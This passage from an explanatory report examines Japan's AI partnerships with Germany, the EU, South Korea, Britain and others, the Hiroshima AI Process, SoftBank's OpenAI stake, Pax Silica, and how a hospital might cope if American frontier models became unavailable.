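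That could help with one of Japan's weakest layers, but each service described as "sovereign" needs to be checked. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud offers German public offices a sovereign cloud based on Microsoft's technology. Local staff run it in German data centres, which gives customers more protection than an ordinary Microsoft account, but it still needs software updates from Microsoft.

The leaders also listed industrial AI and robotics among the fields where they want stronger supply chains. Japan and Germany have similar strengths in both fields. A machine-tool maker in Stuttgart and a car-parts factory in Nagoya may both have years of recordings showing how a drill vibrates before it breaks. A developer could train a better warning system on both sets of recordings than on either alone. But German and Japanese manufacturers compete for the same customers and may not want to share.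 Another difficulty is that Germany's best-known robot maker, Kuka, belongs to the Chinese company Midea.

Trade policy could also be an obstacle. Takaichi told Merz that she was strongly concerned about a proposed EU law to support European industry. Industry minister Akazawa complained the same day that planned incentives for electric cars could hurt Japanese carmakers, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. In response, the leaders endorsed a "Made with" approach in place of "Made in", under which each side should consider the other's companies when it supports its own. This matters for AI too, because if European governments decided to buy only European cloud services, they would exclude NTT along with Amazon.

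Japan and Germany could expand their cooperation on AI at other meetings. They expected to hold their third round of economic-security talks by the end of 2026, and they hope to bring several ministers together in Berlin in 2027.

### The European Union's more practical approach

Japanese ministers and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held the fourth EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council in Brussels on 5 May 2026. Their main promise on AI, for which they gave no deadline, was to sign a further agreement, a "Cooperation Arrangement" on research, innovation and safety, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips*.

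They also agreed to share their experience of using AI in government and to better understand each other's AI laws. A Japanese company selling an AI product in Europe has to follow the EU's AI Act, however relaxed Japan's own law is. The ministers are working towards accepting each other's security certificates for internet-connected devices, but they did not agree to recognise each other's rules on AI.

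The ministers made more progress on the things an AI industry needs. Their joint statement, 総務省's *第4回日EUデジタルパートナーシップ閣僚級会合における共同声明* (2026), published by Japan's communications ministry, covers several:

- **Chips:** Japan and the EU already warn each other about supply problems caused by disasters or politics. They decided to widen the arrangement, which dates from 2023, and share information faster.
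- **Research data:** They finished talks on letting personal data move more freely from the EU to Japanese universities. A joint study of medical scans, for example, should need less legal paperwork.
- **Industrial data:** They are connecting a Japanese and a European data system so that companies can share figures on the carbon footprint of car batteries.
- **Networks:** Researchers from both sides are working on 6G, including the use of AI in wireless networks. The governments also support a cable route through the Arctic.

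Officials already use the warning system for chips, so it is further along than the search for weak points that Japan and India agreed on in July. If a fire closed a chemicals plant in Japan, a European chipmaker might hear about it early enough to order elsewhere. But early notice would help much less in a shortage of Nvidia processors.

The council is due to meet again in Tokyo in 2027.

### South Korea, a supplier and a rival

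Japanese Prime Minister Ishiba and South Korean President Lee Jae-myung named AI as a field for cooperation when they met in Tokyo in August 2025. On 5 February 2026, officials from the two countries' foreign ministries held talks that covered AI. The two governments do not appear to have announced a joint AI project since.

Japan's AI projects cannot do without South Korean memory, because large AI processors need very fast memory beside them and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. South Korean factories in turn use Japanese wafers, chemicals and machines. Japan therefore has more reason to work closely on hardware with South Korea than with most of the countries on Kyodo's list. But the memory usually reaches Japan inside an Nvidia product, so good relations with Seoul would not protect Japan from an American restriction on processors.

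Japan and South Korea are rivals in AI models. Lee wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan wants to rank behind only the United States and China. South Korea has been stricter than Japan about what counts as a domestic model. In January 2026 its government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from a programme for domestic models because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Japan supported Rakuten's model even though it was based on DeepSeek.

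A shared model would save Japan and South Korea money, and their languages have similar grammar. But each government would have to explain to voters why it was paying for an AI industry partly based in the other country. South Koreans also remember Japan's 2019 export controls.

### Britain has agreed to talks, Brazil only to prepare them

Takaichi visited London on 14 June 2026, two days after the American order against Anthropic. According to the British government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Takaichi of Japan* (2026), she and the British prime minister welcomed a new Frontier Technology Partnership meant to combine British research with Japanese manufacturing. In a joint text from the same day, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2026), they agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI.

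Kyodo reported in July that officials were still arranging the first meeting. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December, so Britain is at roughly the same stage as Germany.

Britain could help Japan most with testing AI models. Its AI Security Institute often examines American models before release, and Japan's smaller institute could learn from its methods. British companies are less likely to supply a replacement for American models, because Britain's leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

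The only public information on Brazil is Kyodo's report that officials were preparing a first meeting. Brazil could be a useful partner because it has some of the world's largest rare earth reserves and gets most of its electricity from hydro, wind and solar power, which suits data centres. Japan and Brazil do not yet appear to have agreed on the subjects of their AI talks.

Japan has included AI in broader agreements with other countries. In January 2026, Japan and Italy agreed to promote cooperation in fields including "AI robotics", according to their *Japan Italy Joint Statement* (2026). Japan and Australia plan closer research ties in areas including AI and data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Japan expand cooperation on AI, supply chains and resilience*.

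### What the Hiroshima AI Process asks of developers

The Hiroshima AI Process is named after the G7 summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In October 2023 G7 leaders published 11 voluntary guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct that is also voluntary.

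Before releasing a new model, a company that follows the code tests it for serious dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The company publishes what the model can do, where it fails and which uses are unsuitable. After release, it watches for misuse and shares information about incidents with governments and other companies. The code also covers protecting the model from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and safeguarding personal data and copyrighted work.

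In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system for the code. Developers answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. Buyers can therefore compare how American and Japanese suppliers describe their safety work, but they largely have to trust those descriptions because the OECD does not audit them. Companies also face no fines for breaking the code.

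Countries outside the G7 can support the process through its Friends Group, which Kishida launched as prime minister in May 2024. The group began with 49 countries and regions and has since grown to more than 50. In February 2026, Takaichi announced that the group's ministers would meet in Tokyo in March to discuss AI use, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026).

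### A common reference that includes the United States

The process gives Japanese diplomats a text that many governments have already accepted. France and India endorsed it in their AI statements with Japan, and Japan included it in its offer to South-East Asia. According to CADE's *EU and Japan deepen strategic digital, cybersecurity, and AI cooperation*, the EU reaffirmed its support at a 2025 summit with Japan. In May 2026, EU and Japanese ministers urged more governments and companies, including those in the Global South, to support the principles and join the Friends Group.

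The code is easy for governments to support because it is voluntary and does not require them to change their own laws. For the same reason, a country's support is weak evidence of how it will treat AI companies.

Japan may also gain commercially. If a buyer in Jakarta asks suppliers about the Hiroshima code, several Japanese companies can point to reports they have already submitted. Google and Microsoft have reported too, so the advantage is mainly over suppliers that have not, including the big Chinese developers.

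The United States helped write the principles, and American companies were prominent among the first to report, so Japan can promote the process without appearing to organise its partners against its ally. But the process does not protect Japan from American decisions, because the G7 wrote the code for AI developers and its members did not promise to keep one another supplied. Anthropic's Japanese customers lost access to Fable 5 in June even though the company had answered the OECD's questions.

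Five days after that order, Takaichi promoted the process at a working lunch on AI during the G7 summit in Evian. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Sakana AI attended, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Takaichi spoke about the opportunities and serious risks of frontier AI. The ministry's summary records no complaint from her about the cutoff.

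### Japan's bid for an AI summit

Governments have held a series of AI summits since Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Switzerland is due to host in 2027, and Japan wants to host a later one.

Takaichi has gathered support from several partners for Japan to host an AI summit. Macron backed the idea in April, according to Japan's foreign ministry (外務省, 2026). The EU welcomed the possibility in May, Britain promised support in June, and India and Germany responded favourably in July and October respectively. In the British text, the leaders placed the Japanese summit after Switzerland's. If the series continues at about one summit a year, the earliest realistic date would be 2028.

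Over the summer, Japan became more definite about hosting a summit. In June Takaichi spoke of working "with a view to hosting" one. On 7 July her parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, Yohei Onishi, announced at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that Japan would host it "at the earliest opportunity", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). He also discussed the plan with ministers and officials from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands. As of early December, the government does not appear to have named a year or city.

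A summit's host has a large say in its agenda. India emphasised what AI could do for developing countries when it hosted, and Takaichi has linked a Japanese summit to "trustworthy AI", which she associates with robots, specialised models and data from Japanese factories. She wants to prepare the summit with technology companies as well as governments, and many of the companies she would most need to attract are American.

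## Japan's American suppliers and the debate over what the partnerships can achieve

Japan has moved closer to American AI suppliers while looking for partners elsewhere. SoftBank, one of the five Japanese companies at the Paris talks in June 2026, has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI. That is roughly ten times what the Japanese government plans to spend over five years on its foundation model for robots. Researchers disagree about how much partnerships with countries like India and France can change while Japan relies so heavily on American companies.

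### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in September 2024. In March 2025 it committed up to $40 billion more, a quarter of which came from other investors. It paid the last part that December, bringing its stake to about 11 per cent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal instalments, on terms set out in its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the second instalment on 1 July with borrowed money, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The third payment, made on 1 October with money from a bond sale, brought SoftBank's stake to about 13 per cent, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

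SoftBank valued its stake in OpenAI at $99.6 billion in November and has taken out a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to the shares, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). SoftBank is also one of the main investors in Noetra, the company developing Japan's robot model, and plans to build data centres in Japan. If OpenAI lost much of its value, SoftBank might have less to spend on Japanese AI.

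The two companies also launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, in November 2025. It sells Japanese businesses an AI system called Crystal intelligence, as Digital Watch reported. The system connects OpenAI's models to a company's own records and software. SoftBank said in February 2025 that its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, so it is a large customer as well as an owner.

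SoftBank owns 13 per cent of OpenAI, so some of OpenAI's profits may eventually reach Japan. But SoftBank cannot exempt its customers from an American export order, and every company that builds its daily work around Crystal intelligence will find it harder to change models later.

### American data centres and Japanese money

American cloud companies announced large investments in Japan in 2024:

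- **Amazon** planned to spend 2.26 trillion yen, or about $15 billion, on data centres around Tokyo and Osaka by 2027.
- **Oracle** planned to spend more than $8 billion over ten years.
- **Microsoft** planned to spend $2.9 billion over two years.

Amazon's plan alone is worth more than twice the state aid for the robot model. These investments give Japanese customers more computing power in Japan, but American companies control it.

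Japan is also paying for infrastructure in the United States. In July 2025 Ishiba's government promised $550 billion in investment and loans there in return for lower American tariffs on Japanese goods. The first projects, announced in February 2026, include a $33 billion gas-fired power complex in Ohio, which a SoftBank subsidiary is to run. It should produce 9.2 gigawatts, and data centres are expected to be important customers. The state lender JBIC, which also lent money for NTT's data centres in India, is to help finance the wider programme.

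On 28 October 2025, a week after Takaichi took office, her government signed its main technology agreement with the United States, a memorandum known as the Technology Prosperity Deal. Science Minister Kimi Onoda and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed it during Trump's visit to Tokyo. It covers AI, 6G, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and other fields. The two governments agreed to promote exports of the whole AI stack and to bring their AI testing institutes closer together. The United States did not promise to keep Japan supplied with AI models, and the June 2026 order made no exception for Japan.

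### Pax Silica

Japan also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It joined in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. India followed on 20 February 2026, as its disputes with Washington over tariffs and energy were easing, according to Roy (2026) in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*.

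The EU joined in late June despite France's initial opposition, and by September the group had 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan's Indian, French and German partners are therefore all linked to the American group, either directly or through the EU. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

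Pax Silica could help Japan with one of its most urgent problems, China's control of critical minerals. Its value for AI models is less certain. Bhandari (2026) wrote in March, in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *India Signs the Pax Silica*, that Washington wanted to offer trusted partners the full range of American AI technology and had not yet attached any licensing requirements. The June order then covered users in every member country.

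Membership may also limit what else Japan can join. Brookings reports that in August Reuters obtained a draft US State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) notes that 29 countries, mostly from the Global South, had signed the organization's founding accord in Shanghai in July.

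Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. Japan's dialogues probably would not count as duplicative, because they are loose and most of the partners are friendly to the United States. But Brookings worried that the broad wording could also discourage countries from building AI together without Washington, so Japan has good reason to keep calling its own network "open".

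### A hospital loses its model overnight

Suppose doctors at a hospital in Nagoya use an American model, through Amazon's cloud, to turn several weeks of ward notes into a one-page discharge summary for the patient's family doctor. Then one night Washington stops foreigners from using any American frontier model, a wider ban than the one in June.

Buying the model through Amazon would not protect the hospital. In June, customers of the big cloud platforms lost Anthropic's models when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), points out that ordinary continuity plans did not cover this. Companies plan for faults that a supplier can fix, but Anthropic could not lift a legal ban.

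The next morning the patient records are still there, but the software no longer produces summaries. Doctors can write them by hand, so the hospital can keep treating patients, although some will go home later than planned. To get the software working again, the hospital needs a model it can run in Japan.

It also needs enough memory. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 31 billion parameters takes up 62 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 processor, the type in Japan's ABCI supercomputer, has 141 gigabytes.

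| Model | Country | Released | Parameters | H200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Japan | 2025 | 31 billion | 1 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 2026 | 105 billion | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 2025 | 675 billion | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 40 |

These are minimums for uncompressed models. Compression can reduce them by half or more, but a model also needs working memory and spare capacity to serve many users. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors for its Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

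PLaMo was built for Japanese and would be the easiest to install. Sarvam's model would first need work on its Japanese. Mistral's model is larger and more general, but the hospital would need a much more expensive machine to run it.

No public test appears to compare these models on Japanese hospital notes, so the nearest evidence comes from exams. In 2025 Preferred Networks, which makes PLaMo, adapted Alibaba's Qwen to Japanese medicine and reported that it answered about 87 per cent of questions from Japan's medical licensing exam correctly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, scored about the same. The result suggests that a Japanese company can make a useful medical model, but this one was built on a Chinese model, and exam questions are much tidier than three weeks of ward notes. The best American models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

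A hospital that had prepared could switch within hours. An unprepared hospital would have to find processors, install a model, connect it to the records and check its summaries for dangerous mistakes, which could take months. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model stored on machines in their own country. The US government also advises its national-security agencies to use several suppliers.

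Losing Amazon's cloud as well would do much more damage if the hospital kept its patient records there. When ransomware disabled the records at Osaka General Medical Center in October 2022, staff went back to paper, and the hospital took more than two months to recover fully. Many Japanese hospitals still keep records on their own servers, which would protect those records if Amazon's cloud became unavailable.

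Sakura Internet could provide a Japanese replacement if it had enough capacity to serve the hospital while thousands of other customers were also seeking it. French and Indian cloud companies would be less useful because, under official Japanese guidelines, companies that store medical data should keep it within reach of Japanese law. Privacy law also makes it easier to send personal data to the EU, which Japan recognises as having equivalent protection, than to India. The hospital could therefore use an Indian or French model much more easily than an Indian or French server.

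Some customers are trying to reduce this risk. The London think tank Chatham House found that middle powers were moving towards domestic clouds and open-source models because of worries about the American CLOUD Act.

All of these replacements would probably run on Nvidia processors. A ban on new sales would affect the hospital only after a few years, when it needed to replace its machines, as with Noetra's planned data centre. France and India would face the same shortage. Preferred Networks' own processor might eventually run PLaMo at the hospital instead.

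In this example, the hospital can recover from losing its model if it has prepared. It would have more trouble replacing its cloud, and it would have years to deal with a chip shortage. India and France are useful mainly as sources of models, and Sarvam and Mistral already let anyone download some of their models without a government agreement.

### Would pooling give middle powers enough scale?

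*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer but has enough influence to affect how companies use AI there. Brookings argues that such countries should pool money, computing power and data because separate national projects are too small. It proposes a coalition built around Japan, South Korea and Europe.

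The coalition would concentrate on robots and industrial AI for places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies. A Japanese developer could then show a bank that it had customers in Germany and South Korea, and borrow to serve them. Factories could use federated training to train a shared model without sending their raw data to competitors. Each factory trains a copy on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model's parameters.

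How useful this would be depends on what the countries want to build:

- **A usable national model** costs $8 million to $14 million to train on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico. Japan can easily pay for this alone.
- **A cluster of 100,000 processors**, a common size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski. Noetra plans to have a little over a quarter as many processors.
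- **A whole coalition in industrial AI**, including chips, energy and factories, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, by Brookings' estimate. Europe and its partners can realistically provide tens of billions at present.

Five American technology companies together expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Even a successful coalition would be much smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.

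Latecomers need less computing power to match an existing model. The amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months, according to the same study. At that rate, matching today's model in two years would take only about an eighth as much. A coalition could stay a year or two behind the leaders for far less money. Its models would be good enough to write a hospital's discharge summaries, though perhaps not to defend the hospital's network against an attacker with a newer model.

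Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. European governments have argued over where to put data centres and whose companies should lead, and Brookings criticises the EU for announcing large sums and then committing much less. In February 2025 the EU set out to mobilise €200 billion for AI. By July 2026 it and its members were offering up to €10 billion in public money for large AI data centres. Japan and South Korea have their own rivalry and might not do better.

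Brookings also expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip sales. It suggests that the coalition buy reserve stocks of chips together and make clear that it still wants American partners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that the United States lead a joint project with its allies, which would avoid this conflict. Sharing the costs makes sense there too, since a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. But Japan would again depend on the United States to decide who could use the result.

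Japan's agreements are a long way from either plan. Its most detailed AI statement is with India, which is not at the centre of the coalition Brookings describes, and its AI talks with South Korea have barely started. None of its partners has promised to buy Japanese AI.

### Being needed instead of being self-sufficient

Sahdev, an Indian physicist and columnist, prefers a cheaper strategy. He argues that India cannot outspend Silicon Valley and should make itself too useful for others to shut out. He notes that South Korea did not invent semiconductors but became essential to making them. Japan's Cabinet has a similar aim when it talks about indispensability.

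He raises a good objection to his own argument, which is that a country that borrows computing power from Japan as well as renting models from America has "merely acquired two landlords instead of one". He answers that Japan needs Indian engineers, so neither country would want to end the arrangement. This is more persuasive for Japan and India than for Japan and the United States. Washington cut off Japanese users in June 2026 even though Japan was already a major supplier of wafers and chip-making chemicals.

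Indispensability could still help Japan. The June order was not aimed at Japan, and nobody in Washington seems to have weighed Japan's wafers against Anthropic's models. In a longer dispute, American companies that needed Japanese materials might press their government to settle. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American AI companies have a similar interest because they earn more and more from foreign customers, but add that the June order overrode it. Even though indispensability may shorten a cutoff, a hospital would still need an alternative from the first day.

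In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Sakana AI co-founder Ren Ito puts more weight on that first day (Ito, 2026). He argues that the advantage will go to those who can "evaluate, select and orchestrate many models", whoever owns them. Sakana sells Fugu, a system that does this, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

Andrew Capistrano of the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, who has no product to sell, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Japan should control the layer that chooses between models, checks their answers and fits them into people's work. A company that runs this layer gains valuable knowledge about which model is best at which job. He also sees a market in the Global South for systems that do not tie customers to one supplier. But he accepts that switching between models cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

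On India, Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they do not have to depend on the United States or China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a country behind the frontier may gain more from using AI quickly than from owning it. Japan faces this choice as it campaigns to increase its own AI use.

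### The open-weight fallback and its limits

Japan may not need partners for a basic fallback, because developers have published many capable models that it can download and keep. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run such models for its government and critical services at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

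How well Kimi K3 works as a fallback depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested its hacking ability. On a simulated company network where a complete break-in took 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. Still, a Japanese bank that used Kimi to look for weaknesses in its own systems would probably miss some that Mythos could find.

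Falling back on open-weight models would also leave governments partly dependent on China and the United States. The best ones are mostly Chinese, and according to reports in July, Washington was considering restricting access to them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others publicly defended open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They advise governments to keep their own copies of the models, in case websites stop offering them, and to own enough machines to run them.

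Japan would also need newer versions from time to time, and its partners could help supply them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that most national AI models with a known origin are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and that three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama was the most common, with France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. If Japan helped pay for new open models from Mistral, Sarvam or Japan's National Institute of Informatics, it would depend less on Meta and Alibaba continuing to give theirs away.

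### What can a declaration change?

Sceptics can point out that national AI programmes have so far done little to reduce reliance on American suppliers. Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments have publicly committed to sovereign AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. More than three-fifths of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A joint statement with no budget is unlikely to reduce this reliance if a billion-dollar data centre still runs on Nvidia processors.

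Woodward and Rogoyski largely share this view of the technology. They do not believe that any country outside the United States and China is on its way to independent frontier AI, but they still see a use for diplomacy. Britain has good researchers, testers and computers, and they think its remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, because it cannot buy a guarantee that American models will stay available. They want allies to negotiate for published rules on when Washington may restrict a model, as well as advance consultation and exemptions for friendly countries.

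A firmer agreement could follow the example of the International Energy Agency. Its members, including Japan, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they release these stocks together in an emergency. An AI agreement might require each member to keep spare computing power and tested open-weight models for the other members' hospitals and banks. Japan's statements with India and Germany on access to advanced models commit the countries to far less.

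Even a firm American promise might not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Japan built a smaller system, Michibiki, which mainly makes GPS more accurate in and around Japan. The government is adding satellites so that the system can eventually provide positions without GPS.
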